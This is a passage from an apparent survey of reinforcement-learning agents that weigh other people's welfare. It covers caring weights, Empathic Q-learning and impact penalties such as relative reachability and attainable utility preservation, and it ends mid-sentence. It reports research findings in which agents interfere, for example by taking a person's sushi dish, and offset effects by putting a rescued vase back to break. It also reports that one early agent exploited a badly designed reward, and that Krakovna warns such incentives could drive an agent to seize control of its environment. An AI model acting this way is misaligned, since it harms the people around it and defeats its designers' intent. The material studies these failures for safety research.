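Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 raises the share by 0.4. If Room 2 is d steps further, the agent goes there once 0.4 × c exceeds d, so the weight c must be above 2.5 × d. Moving the key from Room 2 to the Common Area adds only 0.2, so if that takes e more steps, c must be above 5 × e. Each extra step to the Common Area requires twice the weight because the second move brings in half as many people as the first.

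The agent chose Room 1 at a weight of 1 and Room 2 at a weight of 5, so Room 2 must be one or two steps further away than Room 1. By the same reasoning, the Common Area is between one and five steps further than Room 2. If these distances were one and four steps, the agent would switch to Room 2 at a weight of 2.5 and to the Common Area at 20.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe the weight here as a "budget", the amount of negative reward the agent will accept so that someone else can carry out a task. An agent with a budget of 25 would walk up to 25 extra steps to turn certain failure into certain success for the next user. It would walk only five extra steps for E, who comes one time in five.

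The agent only ever uses Room 2 because going from Room 1 to Room 2 gains more per step than going from Room 2 to the Common Area. If Room 2 were four steps further than Room 1 and the Common Area one step beyond that, the gain per step would be 0.1 on the first stretch and 0.2 on the second. The agent would then switch straight from Room 1 to the Common Area at a weight of 5/0.6, about 8.3, and would not choose Room 2 at any weight.

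### The doll

The doll experiment keeps the weight fixed and changes what the agent means by the welfare of others. Six agents, each with its own entrance, want to play with a doll and go back out the way they came. The acting agent plays first and decides where to leave the doll. At a caring weight of 10, the best place depends on what goes into the bonus:

| What the agent counts | Where the doll ends up |
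|---|---|
| Nothing for others | The agent takes it away |
| The average return | As close as possible to the majority |
| The lowest return | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only | Where the agent found it |
| Its own return, as if it came back next | At its own entrance |

In an earlier workshop paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that the doll ends up in the same places at a weight of 5. Its destination therefore depends on the choice of welfare measure, not on whether the weight is 5 or 10.

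A made-up corridor shows why the measures disagree. Five people enter at squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the doll lies on square 8, and the acting agent's own steps don't count.

| Doll on square | Total distance | Longest distance | Losses compared with square 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 0 |

An agent that counts the average moves the doll to square 2. This brings the doll a total of 22 squares closer to four people and takes it 6 squares farther from the person at square 10. An agent that counts only the worst-off person chooses square 5, which is three squares closer to the person at square 10 than square 2 is, but a total of ten squares farther from the other four. An agent that counts only losses leaves the doll where it is, because any move to the left hurts the person at square 10 and the agent ignores the others' gains.

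### Which measures lead to sacrifice

An agent that counts average welfare will give up more than others gain once the caring weight is high enough, as in the garden. An agent that counts only the worst-off person's welfare can make the sacrifice at a much lower weight, because the minimum puts all of the weight on one person, while an average over five people gives each a fifth. In the mail room, Room 1 and Room 2 would both score 0 under the minimum, since E can reach neither. With the distances of one and four steps, the agent would go straight to the Common Area at a weight of 5 instead of 20.

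The minimum also covers every guess about later users that has a probability above zero, so a visitor who almost never comes can determine where the key goes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that covering such unlikely cases may be desirable for avoiding rare disasters.

When the minimum is combined with separate weights, raising a person's weight can make the agent attend to them later. In the formula from their 2021 paper, the agent multiplies each person's expected return by that person's weight and takes the lowest product. When returns are negative, as they are when every step costs 1, a higher weight lowers a person's product, so the agent attends to them sooner. When returns are positive, a higher weight raises the product, so the agent attends to them later. Suppose Ann can expect 4 and Ben 6, and both have a weight of 1. The agent attends to Ann. If the designer doubles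 Ann's weight to favour her, the products become 8 and 6, and the agent attends to Ben.

An agent that counts only others' losses gets no reward for helping them. It would walk round the garden but would not build the fence at any weight, because what the owner can expect at the start already includes agent 3's trespass. It may still make large sacrifices to avoid doing harm. At a weight of 10, it would walk nine extra steps to spare someone the loss of one.

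Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that this type of agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it. This can happen when a single value function covers several effects or several people. If the corridor agent compared only the total distance with its starting level, it would not count moving the doll to square 2 as a loss, and the person at square 10 would have no protection. The agent has to make the comparison separately for each person, and even then it may break someone's cup and compensate them with a favour.

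### Groups, ranks and votes

In their 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues apply these ideas to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making an AI system fit the variety of people's values. They hold that an agent should pursue its own goals in a way that adds to the welfare of the whole group and preserves other people's ability to reach theirs. It need not conform to everyone's preferences or to social norms. The paper has no new experiments. It reuses the garden example, naming the owner Alice and agent 3 Bob, and adds three ways of setting the weights.

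A weight can apply to a group instead of an individual. If four of the people in the corridor form one group and the person at square 10 forms another, equal weights on the groups give that person as much influence as the other four together. The choice of groups therefore affects the result as much as the choice of weights.

Weights can also depend on how well people are doing. The generalised Gini welfare function gives more weight to people with lower expected returns, so it lies between the average and the minimum. In the corridor, an agent that counts the person with the longest walk three times and everyone else once puts the doll on square 3, between the average's square 2 and the minimum's square 5. The extra weight always goes to whoever is currently worst off, so it moves to someone else once that person has been helped enough. The garden's owner, by contrast, keeps a weight of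 10 however well things go.

Finally, the members of a subgroup could vote, and the agent would use the result to build one value function for the group. Many voting methods need only each person's ranking of the outcomes, so nobody has to convert one member's gains into another's. Minorities can still lose, however. In the corridor, square 2 beats every other square in a head-to-head majority vote, which leaves the person at square 10 no better off than under the average. The agent must also still weigh one group's value function against another's.

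### The kitchen

All of these schemes assume that the agent knows what the others can do. The kitchen experiment tests that assumption with one later user and a caring weight of 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared an agent that ignores the next cook, one that imagines itself as the next cook, and one that has the next cook's true value function. The second is adapted from Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks, but without the baseline state.

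Each cell below gives the acting agent's extra steps, then the next cook's. Both are relative to the number of steps each would need if it started from the original kitchen and acted only for itself.

| Task | Ignores the next cook | Imagines itself as the next cook | Knows the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot cook | 1, cannot cook | 2, 0 |
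| Salt | 0, cannot cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, an agent that leaves the fridge open ruins the remaining ingredients, and closing it takes one step. In the cookies task, the agent turns on an oven it does not need, which takes one step and saves the next cook two. It should start doing this when it gives the next cook's steps half the weight of its own. Imagining itself as the next cook works in both tasks because the two cooks have the same needs.

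It fails where they differ. In the peanut task, the earlier example of the cook with an allergy, the agent uses a step to clean, which doesn't help the cook. This is worse than ignoring the cook, as measured by the two returns.

The failure in the salt task is milder. The acting agent is tall and puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to reach it, although a lower shelf would have taken the agent no more effort. As in the peanut task, a higher caring weight would not help. Leaving the doll at the acting agent's own entrance is the same mistake on a larger scale, because in that task the agent makes an extra effort for a future user who is only itself.

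The experimenters designed the four tasks to bring out these differences, so the table doesn't measure how often such mistakes would occur in a real kitchen. But the mistakes are easy to make, because an agent always has access to its own rewards and seldom to anyone else's. Bussmann and colleagues base their method, Empathic Q-learning, on guessing others' rewards from the agent's own.

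## Empathic Q-learning: guessing others' welfare from one's own rewards

The Craft World agent starts with the bystander's exact value function. In 2019, Bussmann and colleagues tried to do without one. Their agent estimates another agent's welfare from how well off it would itself be in the same position, an idea loosely based on the golden rule.

### Swapping places

The method extends the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action and so does the job of the table in Craft World. It works in four steps:

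1. A first network learns the agent's own values from its own rewards, as in ordinary Q-learning.
2. After each action, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other have swapped positions.
3. The first network estimates the best return the agent could get from the swapped position. The program treats this number as the other's welfare.
4. A second network learns a mixture of the two values, and the agent takes the action with the highest mixture.

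The second network learns towards this target:

mixed value = β × (r + γ × V(own next position)) + (1 − β) × γ × V(other's next position)

Here r is the agent's reward for the step, γ the discount factor, V the best value the first network finds from a position, and β the selfishness share. When β is 1, the agent is an ordinary deep Q-network.

Both V terms come from the selfish network, so the calculation assumes that the agent will act selfishly from the next step on. The mixture is therefore not quite the sum of two returns, and equal weights may not give the highest total for the two agents.

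Bussmann and colleagues wrote the swap by hand. It also requires information a real robot would lack, because the program swaps the two agents even when the other agent is outside the robot's field of view.

### A cat and nine batteries

In the first of two gridworlds, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps operating, up to 500. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat harms the robot, the episode ends, and if the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves the room. The cat is the only danger, so a selfish robot gains by getting rid of it.

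Bussmann and colleagues averaged each learning curve over five runs. The more selfish the robot, the more often it harmed the cat and the longer it survived. Less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat, so their shorter survival was partly due to slower learning. An ordinary deep Q-network with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also did less harm, but its designer had to specify that harm in advance.

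In the second gridworld, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1 to whoever collects it, that collector's second is worth 0.9, and so on down. The experimenters measure how evenly the two do:

equality = 2 × the smaller of the two rewards / the sum of the two rewards

Equality is 1 when the robot and the human earn the same and 0 when one of them earns nothing. The robot took fewer batteries as its selfishness fell. At a selfishness of 1 it hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it collected fewer than the human. Equality was highest at 0.5.

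The battery values explain this pattern. Suppose the human picks up every battery the robot leaves. The robot's ninth battery is worth 0.2 to the robot and 1 to a human with none, so the robot should give it up at a caring weight of 0.2. Its fifth is worth 0.6 to each of them, so the robot should give it up at a weight of 1. Its last remaining battery is worth 1 to itself and 0.2 to the human, so the robot should give it up only at a weight of 5.

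| Selfishness share | Caring weight | Batteries the robot should keep | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 or 5 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 0.32 or 0.56 |

The figures in the table are calculations, not measurements. A human who wanders at random finds some batteries even when the robot is selfish, and misses some of those a generous robot leaves.

Bussmann and colleagues discuss no share below 0.25, so their results leave out caring weights above 3. In the calculation, the robot stops collecting altogether at a share of about 0.17, which is in the range they leave out. The cat experiment has a similar gap, and a robot with almost no concern for its own survival might behave quite differently from one that gives the cat equal weight.

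### How a wrong guess moves the switch point

An agent deciding whether to help weighs its own loss against its estimate of the others' gain. If it estimates half the true gain, it must give others twice the weight before it helps. The delivery robot should take its detour at a weight of 1/8, but if it estimates the person's loss as 4 instead of 8, it keeps driving through until the weight reaches 1/4. If an agent sees no loss to others, no weight is enough to make it help, as with the cook who cleaned a kitchen that needed disinfecting.

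An agent that overestimates how much its help benefits someone starts helping at too low a weight on their welfare. The battery robot judges the human's position by what the robot itself could collect there, although the human is a much worse collector. If a battery left behind has only an even chance of reaching the human, the robot should give up its ninth battery at a weight of 0.4, but it would do so at 0.2. Only errors in the estimated difference between two plans change the weight at which the agent switches, so an agent that overrates someone's welfare by the same amount under both plans still switches at the right weight.

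The worst case is a guess with the wrong sign. Bussmann and colleagues mention a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall, though being plugged in would be bad for a cat. Suppose plugging in the cat takes the robot 1 unit of time, and the robot estimates that the cat gains 5 when it really loses 5. The robot plugs the cat in once the weight it gives the cat's welfare exceeds 1/5. At a weight of 2, it would spend up to 10 units of time chasing the cat to do so. The proof that others never do worse as the weight rises applies only to their welfare as the agent estimates it.

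Bussmann and colleagues suggest a more modest "silver rule", under which the agent considers only negative rewards and so tries not to do to others what it would dislike itself. But neither of their gridworlds has negative rewards. Harm to the robot only stops it from collecting more positive ones, so a literal silver rule would not protect the cat unless the designer also penalised the robot for coming to harm. They also propose letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it, which could correct an estimate with the wrong sign.

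### A weight that depends on the situation

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that the other agent may have different goals from the learner. Their agent watches the other and works out its rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. They also replace the fixed selfishness share with one that the agent recalculates for each state and action:

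selfishness share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × ρ))

The agent calculates ρ by subtracting its own prospects after the action from the other's, then dividing by the largest such gap that any available action would produce. The designer chooses the sensitivity k. Expressed as a caring weight, the formula is e^(−k × ρ). The weight is 1 when both have equal prospects, above 1 when the other is worse off, and below 1 when the agent is worse off. If k is 0, the weight is always 1.

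They tested this in the video game Pacman, where Pacman is the learner and a ghost hunts it. Pacman earns 50 for harming the ghost and loses 500 if the ghost kills it. On the smallest board, with k at 1, the agent settled on a selfishness share of 0.27 for actions that harm the ghost and 0.86 for actions that get Pacman killed. The inferred rewards of the ghost were −290 for the first event and 28 for the second. Counting only the reward for the event itself, Pacman's score is then:

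| Event | Only self | Constant share of 0.5 | Share set by the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman harms the ghost | 50 | −120 | −198 |
| The ghost kills Pacman | −500 | −236 | −426 |

A constant share of 0.5 makes Pacman less willing to harm the ghost, but it also halves Pacman's own loss from dying. The variable share mostly avoids this. Because the weight differs between actions, two plans can carry different weights, so there is no longer a single switch point at which the agent starts to help.

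The empathic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish agent, won more often and earned more reward, so the selfish agent had not found its best policy. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn. Some constant shares also produced many wins with little harm, so the formula's main advantage is that nobody has to search for the right share.

The designer still has to choose k. In a gridworld where only the learner can open a door for the other agent, raising k from 0.5 to 5 lowered the selfishness share for opening it from 0.39 to 0.02, and so raised the caring weight from about 1.6 to 49. In these door gridworlds, a higher k made the learner open the door more often but complete its own task less often.

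*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-Interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* also varies the weight, but according to the relationship between the agents. Each agent gives part of its reward to others as gifts and adjusts the share to avoid being exploited.

### Putting inferred rewards on the right scale

Behaviour alone does not reveal the units of someone's rewards, because doubling all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. Senadeera and colleagues therefore rescale the other's inferred rewards so that their sizes add up to the same total as the learner's own (661 in Pacman). An error in one reward then affects all the rest. If the method wrongly assigns half of the total to something irrelevant, the remaining rewards are halved, and the agent responds to them only when the weight it puts on the other's welfare is twice as high.

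On the smallest board, the inferred reward for the ghost was −257 for an ordinary step, almost as bad as the −290 for harm. On the next larger board, the inferred rewards were −224 for a step and −150 for harm, which would make a step worse for the ghost than an attack.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) again uses the learner's own values to set the scale, but does not assume that both agents like the same things. In one of its examples, a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice understands someone else's pleasure in liquorice by imagining chocolate. A neural network changes the other agent's situation just enough that the learner itself would choose the action it saw the other take. The learner then evaluates the altered situation with its own value function.

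This can correct a wrong sign, since the network can turn liquorice into chocolate. It cannot detect a difference in strength, because the method assumes that for everything one agent values, there is something the other values about as much. If the other has twice as much at stake, the learner estimates only half the gain, so it starts helping only when the weight on the other's welfare is twice what should be enough.

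An earlier version, *EMOTE* (2023), compares the new method directly with the sympathy method. In one game, the sympathy method inferred that the other agent disliked having the door open, and the learner opened it less often. In another game, the sympathy method failed to infer that the other agent disliked harm. The new method gave more consistent estimates across layouts.

### Rewards the agent has never had

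*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) applies the golden-rule approach to groups in which every agent learns. Each agent fits a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate how the events it sees affect others. In the paper's five-agent Escape Room game, three agents must pull a lever at the same time, each losing 1 point, before anyone at the door can leave and earn 10 points.

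If two agents are already pulling and the other two are at the door, a third pull brings the others a total of 20, an average of 5 each. Pulling is then worthwhile on that step at a weight of 1/5 on their average reward. If nobody else pulls, pulling achieves nothing, so no weight makes it worthwhile. In one version of the method, tuning selected a weight so low that pulling still counted as a loss, and the group reached only about half of the best possible return. Agents that could see the others' true rewards and had a higher weight learned to pull.

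An agent that has never left through the door has no experience of the reward, so it sees no benefit in another agent's escape, and raising the weight on the other's welfare has no effect. Mohamed and colleagues get around this by adding the value the agent would expect if it were in the other's position, much as Empathic Q-learning does. But when agents could see only part of the map, this addition misled those that disliked being ahead of others, and their cooperation collapsed.

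Another experiment tested misjudged welfare directly, in a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1, so an agent guessing from its own rewards could put another's gain at double or half its true value. Groups that guessed earned about as much as groups that saw the true rewards, and their poorest member did better. This is weak evidence that such errors are harmless, because even agents that saw the true rewards did not leave more apples to those who valued them more, so wrong guesses had little correct behaviour to disrupt.

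### Telling altruism from taste

Inferring rewards from behaviour is harder when the person observed also cares about others, or wishes them ill. Suppose a cook blocks a colleague's way, which lowers the cook's welfare by 1 and the colleague's by 3. If the cook puts a weight of −1 on the colleague's welfare, the colleague's loss counts as a gain, and blocking has a total value of −1 + 3 = 2 to the cook. An observer who assumes that people act only for their own benefit would conclude that blocking raises the cook's own welfare by 2. An AI agent that makes this mistake and tries to help the cook will make blocking easier, which harms both people, and it will try harder if its caring weight is higher.

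The opposite mistake puts altruists at a disadvantage. If the cook values the colleague's welfare as much as their own and the colleague is selfish, adding up what each appears to want counts the colleague's welfare twice and the cook's once.

Villin and Dimitrakakis, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate people's own rewards from their altruism by watching the same people in different groups. When a cook gets a new partner, the cook's own tastes stay the same, but the effect of caring about the partner changes. They prove that if each person appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer can recover everyone's own rewards up to a constant, even without knowing the altruism levels in advance. In a two-player game, three people can form three pairs, so each person appears in two groups.

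In the experiments, when the researchers built more altruistic agents from estimates that mixed taste with altruism, the resulting policies could be hostile. Estimating the two separately let them build agents at altruism levels that nobody in the data had shown. But the method assumes that people know each other's rewards and care equally about everyone they meet. A cook who helps friends and obstructs rivals would not fit the model, because the altruism level the observer is trying to measure would depend on the cook's partner.

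## The sushi belt: when a stronger penalty makes the agent interfere

A designer who doesn't know anyone's rewards can still use an impact penalty, which protects the state of the world instead of a person's welfare. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018 and revised it in 2019. They tested it on small boards, including one where the agent can take a sushi dish from a person who is about to eat it. The agent leaves the dish alone when there is no penalty, but takes it under some versions of the penalty.

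### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Relative reachability charges the agent for states that it could have reached from the baseline state but can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly:

D = sum over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is the reachability of state s from state x. In the simple version it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version it is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor and n is the number of steps the agent needs.

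Suppose a vase is either intact or broken, the agent can break it in one step, and nobody can repair it. With γ at 0.9 and the intact vase as the baseline, breaking it gives:

intact: max(1 − 0, 0) = 1

broken: max(0.9 − 1, 0) = 0

D is therefore 1. The agent gets no credit for being closer to the broken state, because the formula discards gains. If the agent could repair the vase in three steps, the first line would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

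The sum includes states that nobody cares about. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna agreed that a penalty containing no information about human preferences probably cannot be useful. She would describe states as coarsely as possible while keeping the differences that matter to people, so the colour of a vase might count but the position of its molecules would not.

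### A dish that a person is about to eat

On the sushi board, a dish moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions. If it reaches the end, a person eats it. The agent's task has nothing to do with the dish, but it can push the dish off the belt without any loss to itself. The experimenters penalise this in a score that is separate from the agent's reward.

In the revised paper, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability penalty and the starting state as the baseline scored 0, because they removed the dish. So did agents with an attainable utility penalty, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

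The starting state contains an uneaten dish. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and the penalty is the same as if the agent had destroyed it. The agent keeps those states reachable by pushing the dish off the belt. When both plans have the same task return, the agent chooses the one with the smaller penalty at any weight above 0, so the switch point is 0. In the 2018 version of the board, the task reward was always 0, and the size of the weight made no difference to the result.

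If interfering reduces the agent's reward, the agent starts to interfere at a higher penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues also worked through a simplified model by hand, in which removing the dish takes an extra move that reduces the reward by m. Without discounting, removing the dish lowers the total penalty from 7 to 4, so the agent lets the person eat at weights below m/3 and takes the dish at weights above m/3.

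With an inaction baseline, the person has eaten the dish in the comparison state too, so the agent has nothing to preserve. In the same model, removing the dish raises the penalty from 1 to 2, and no penalty weight makes removing it worthwhile.

The revised paper reports only the best result for each design across weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. If "best" means the highest score on that board, the scores of 0 are strong evidence, because none of the eight weights did better. A good score is less informative, because it shows that one weight works but not how far a designer could raise or lower it before the agent's behaviour changed.

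The agent left the dish alone under one penalty with a starting-state baseline. This penalty measures only whether the agent can return to the starting state, which is impossible on this board whatever the agent does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a blog post on these experiments, explains that the penalty is therefore always at its maximum and works like a penalty for moving. Krakovna told AXRP that this result was an artefact of the board, and that she would otherwise expect this penalty to cause interference too.

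The penalty does not account for the person's hunger, and raising its weight gives the agent more reason to take the dish. If the agent instead had a welfare bonus that counted the meal, raising the weight would give it more reason to leave the dish. Krakovna warns that the same incentive could lead an agent to seize control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from using up options.

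Researchers still use the starting state as a baseline. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables and penalises them for moving any others away from their starting values. The penalty has a weight of 10 in two of the paper's algorithms and 2 in a third. If a person changed one of those other variables, an agent trained this way could have a reason to change it back.

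### A vase that the agent rescues and puts back

The inaction baseline also has a problem. On another board, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The baseline state, in which the agent does nothing, therefore contains a broken vase.

After rescuing the vase, the agent would need a few steps to reach the state where the vase is broken, so a discounted penalty lowers its score slightly at every step the vase stays intact. The agent can avoid this penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, because the agent undoes its own effect.

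Suppose the rescue earns 50, putting the vase back costs 1 and breaks it at once, and each step with an intact vase adds 0.01 to the penalty. If 20 steps remain after the rescue, the agent behaves as follows:

| Penalty weight | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Rescues the vase and keeps it off the belt |
| Between 5 and 4,900 | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Above 4,900 | Leaves the vase on the belt |

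The vase survives only at the lowest weights. With 100 steps remaining, the first switch point falls from 5 to 1, or to 0 if putting the vase back is free. Movement was free in the 2018 experiment. When that experiment used an inaction baseline and penalised the agent for how far the vase was from its baseline condition, the agent put the vase back at every weight below a threshold and left it on the belt at higher weights.

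Changing the baseline or dropping the discount can prevent this. With a stepwise baseline, the comparison after the rescue is with a vase that is already safe. Without discounting, the penalty for the rescue is 0, since the agent can still break the vase later. For discounted relative reachability, the three baselines lead to these results:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent removes the dish | Agent does not put the vase back |
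| Inaction | Agent leaves the dish | Agent puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the dish | Agent does not put the vase back |

Krakovna later became less keen on the vase test. She told AXRP that the reward was badly designed because it was given for rescuing the vase rather than for keeping it whole. In her first version of the board, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back. She fixed this by placing the vase out of the agent's reach once the vase was back on the belt.

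A better design would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact. If the agent in the example receives 1 for each such step instead of 50 for the rescue, it keeps the vase off the belt at weights below 100 and leaves it on the belt at weights above 100. It no longer gains anything by rescuing the vase and then breaking it.

### A door the agent should close

The stepwise baseline looked like the best choice in the 2019 revision's experiments. Krakovna and colleagues argue against it in their 2020 paper on future tasks, with an example where offsetting is desirable. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house.

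To catch delayed damage of this kind, a stepwise penalty includes the predicted effects of each action if the agent then does nothing. The agent is therefore penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it closes the door a moment later. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it takes effort and does not reduce the penalty, so a higher weight cannot make the agent close the door and can only keep the agent at home.

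If the baseline is inaction from the start, the outcome is compared with one in which the door is closed and the vase is intact. Suppose closing the door reduces the agent's reward by 1 and breaking the vase has an impact of 5. The agent then closes the door at any penalty weight above 1/5.

The agent should close the door it opened, because leaving it open is not part of buying food, but it should keep the vase safe, because that was the purpose of the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues recommend using as the baseline a world in which the agent never did anything, and they rely on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing effects that are part of the task. But Krakovna told AXRP that she was not satisfied with this baseline either, because it becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been working.

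### Eggs, boxes and short cuts

Even with a good baseline, the penalty's weight must be high enough to deter a harmful short cut but low enough that the agent still does the task. In a hand-worked model of the omelette, where breaking the eggs has an impact of 1, the upper limit on the weight is the reward for the omelette.

The Box board tests both limits. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can quickly clear the way by pushing the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take longer and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. In the 2018 version, the quick path scored 45 and the careful path 43, before the experimenters deducted 10 for a stuck box.

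Relative reachability produced the careful path at weights from 0.05 to 2, a fortyfold range. The range could be this wide because the short cut was worth only 2, while the whole task was worth 43. If the agent had found its best plan at a weight of 0.05, the corner must have added at least 2/0.05 = 40 to the total penalty.

Two simpler penalties failed at every weight tried. One measured whether the agent could restore the starting state. Whichever way it pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and cannot return both itself and the box to where they started, so both pushes receive the same penalty. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a penalty like this is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

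The other penalty measured how far the box was from its original position. It was also the same for both pushes, and it applied at each step until the agent reached the goal. A higher weight therefore made the quick path more attractive.

### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

The 2020 paper gives the agent a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable, because someone may later want it to do something else in the same place. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely. The sushi problem returns because, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out, the bonus depends on the agent's own abilities, and the agent cannot move a dish that someone has eaten.

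Krakovna and colleagues use this set-up to define interference precisely. They set the task reward to 0, and the agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The weight doesn't affect the result, because without a task reward it multiplies the whole objective and doesn't change which policy is best. It matters only when there is also a task reward to balance against the incentive to interfere.

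To remove the incentive to interfere, the paper introduces an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. On a board without chance, the value of each future task is the lower of the agent's value and the reference agent's. If the person would have eaten the dish anyway, the reference agent cannot complete any task that needs it, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. The paper proves that under this rule, doing nothing is optimal when the agent has no current task.

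The proof does not extend to boards with chance events. Suppose a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not stop the person in that one case and should not break the vase in the other nine. Getting both right means comparing the outcome with what would have happened in that particular case without the agent, not with an average over all ten. In a simulation, the designer can replay the same random events without the agent's actions, but it is unclear how to do this in a real room.

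The experiments support the theory on simple boards. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode for agents that calculated the bonus exactly. This Vase board has no belt, and the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal.

| Bonus | Sushi removed | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck (two-box board) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
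| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network were less reliable. Adding the baseline cut their interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode, but on the one-box board they left the box stuck 0.22 times per episode with or without the baseline.

For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. They kept the highest weight at which an exact agent still earned the full task reward, or at which a neural-network agent earned at least 90 per cent of it. This choice protects the vase and the boxes as strongly as the task allows. Without a baseline, however, it also selects the weight most likely to cause interference. In this version of the sushi board, the agent has to take a longer path to remove the dish, so at a low enough weight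 it should leave the person's meal alone. The results cover only the selected weight, so they do not show where the agent starts to interfere.

### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

Krakovna told AXRP that the usual method of starting with a high weight and reducing it relies on a wide range of weights working well, as on the Box board. She did not know whether more complex environments would have such a wide range.

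Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* tested a range of weights for a different, simpler penalty, using a game played on a board full of patterns made of living cells. When the agents' task was to remove certain patterns, the exact weight hardly mattered while it was small. Above about 0.35, their task performance dropped quickly, but damage to other patterns fell to almost nothing only at still higher weights. At the weights in between, the agents performed the task badly and still damaged other patterns, so lowering the weight from a high value would never have reached a good setting.

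In a harder task, where agents had to create patterns, every agent in the sweep scored worse overall than one that did nothing. In a third task, agents had to reach an exit past fragile green patterns and yellow ones that soon recover from any disturbance. Higher weights reduced the damage, but the agents did not reliably learn, at any weight, to walk through the yellow patterns and avoid the green ones.

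## Attainable utility preservation: a penalty weight above which the agent never finishes

One of the penalties on the sushi board measured how much the agent had changed its ability to pursue other goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call this method attainable utility preservation. They tested it on five small boards in a 2020 paper. On the four boards with a target square that the agent should reach, the agent never finishes if the penalty's weight is above 1.

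### The penalty and its scale

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the task reward wrong at first and correct it once they see the mistakes. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to do the task its designers intended, even though nobody has specified that task correctly.

As a substitute, the agent protects its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Each goal gives every possible state of the board a random reward between 0 and 1, so it contains no information about what people want. The attainable utility of a goal is the return the agent could collect from now on if it pursued that goal as well as possible.

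At every step, the formula compares the agent's action with a no-op:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(no-op)|

scale = sum over auxiliary goals of Q(no-op)

reward = R − λ × penalty / scale

Q(action) is the goal's attainable utility if the agent takes that action now, R is the task reward for the step, and λ is the penalty weight. The size of the random rewards is arbitrary, so the formula divides by the scale to express the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could otherwise achieve. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a gain in ability counts as much as a loss.

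Here is a made-up example with two auxiliary goals, A and B. The scale is 60 + 40 = 100.

| Action | Q for A | Q for B | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a crate to the right | 58 | 41 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Push the crate into a corner | 45 | 42 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Enter the target square | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Random goals can protect the crate because a crate stuck in a corner makes many states permanently unreachable, and under most goals some of those states will have high rewards. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase or decrease together.

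### Why the agent stops at a weight of 1

The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the target square, which also ends the episode. Afterwards it can no longer pursue anything, so every auxiliary goal has an attainable utility of 0. The penalty for that last step is the sum of |0 − Q(no-op)| over all the goals, which is the same as the scale. Dividing one by the other gives 1, and the agent's reward for finishing is

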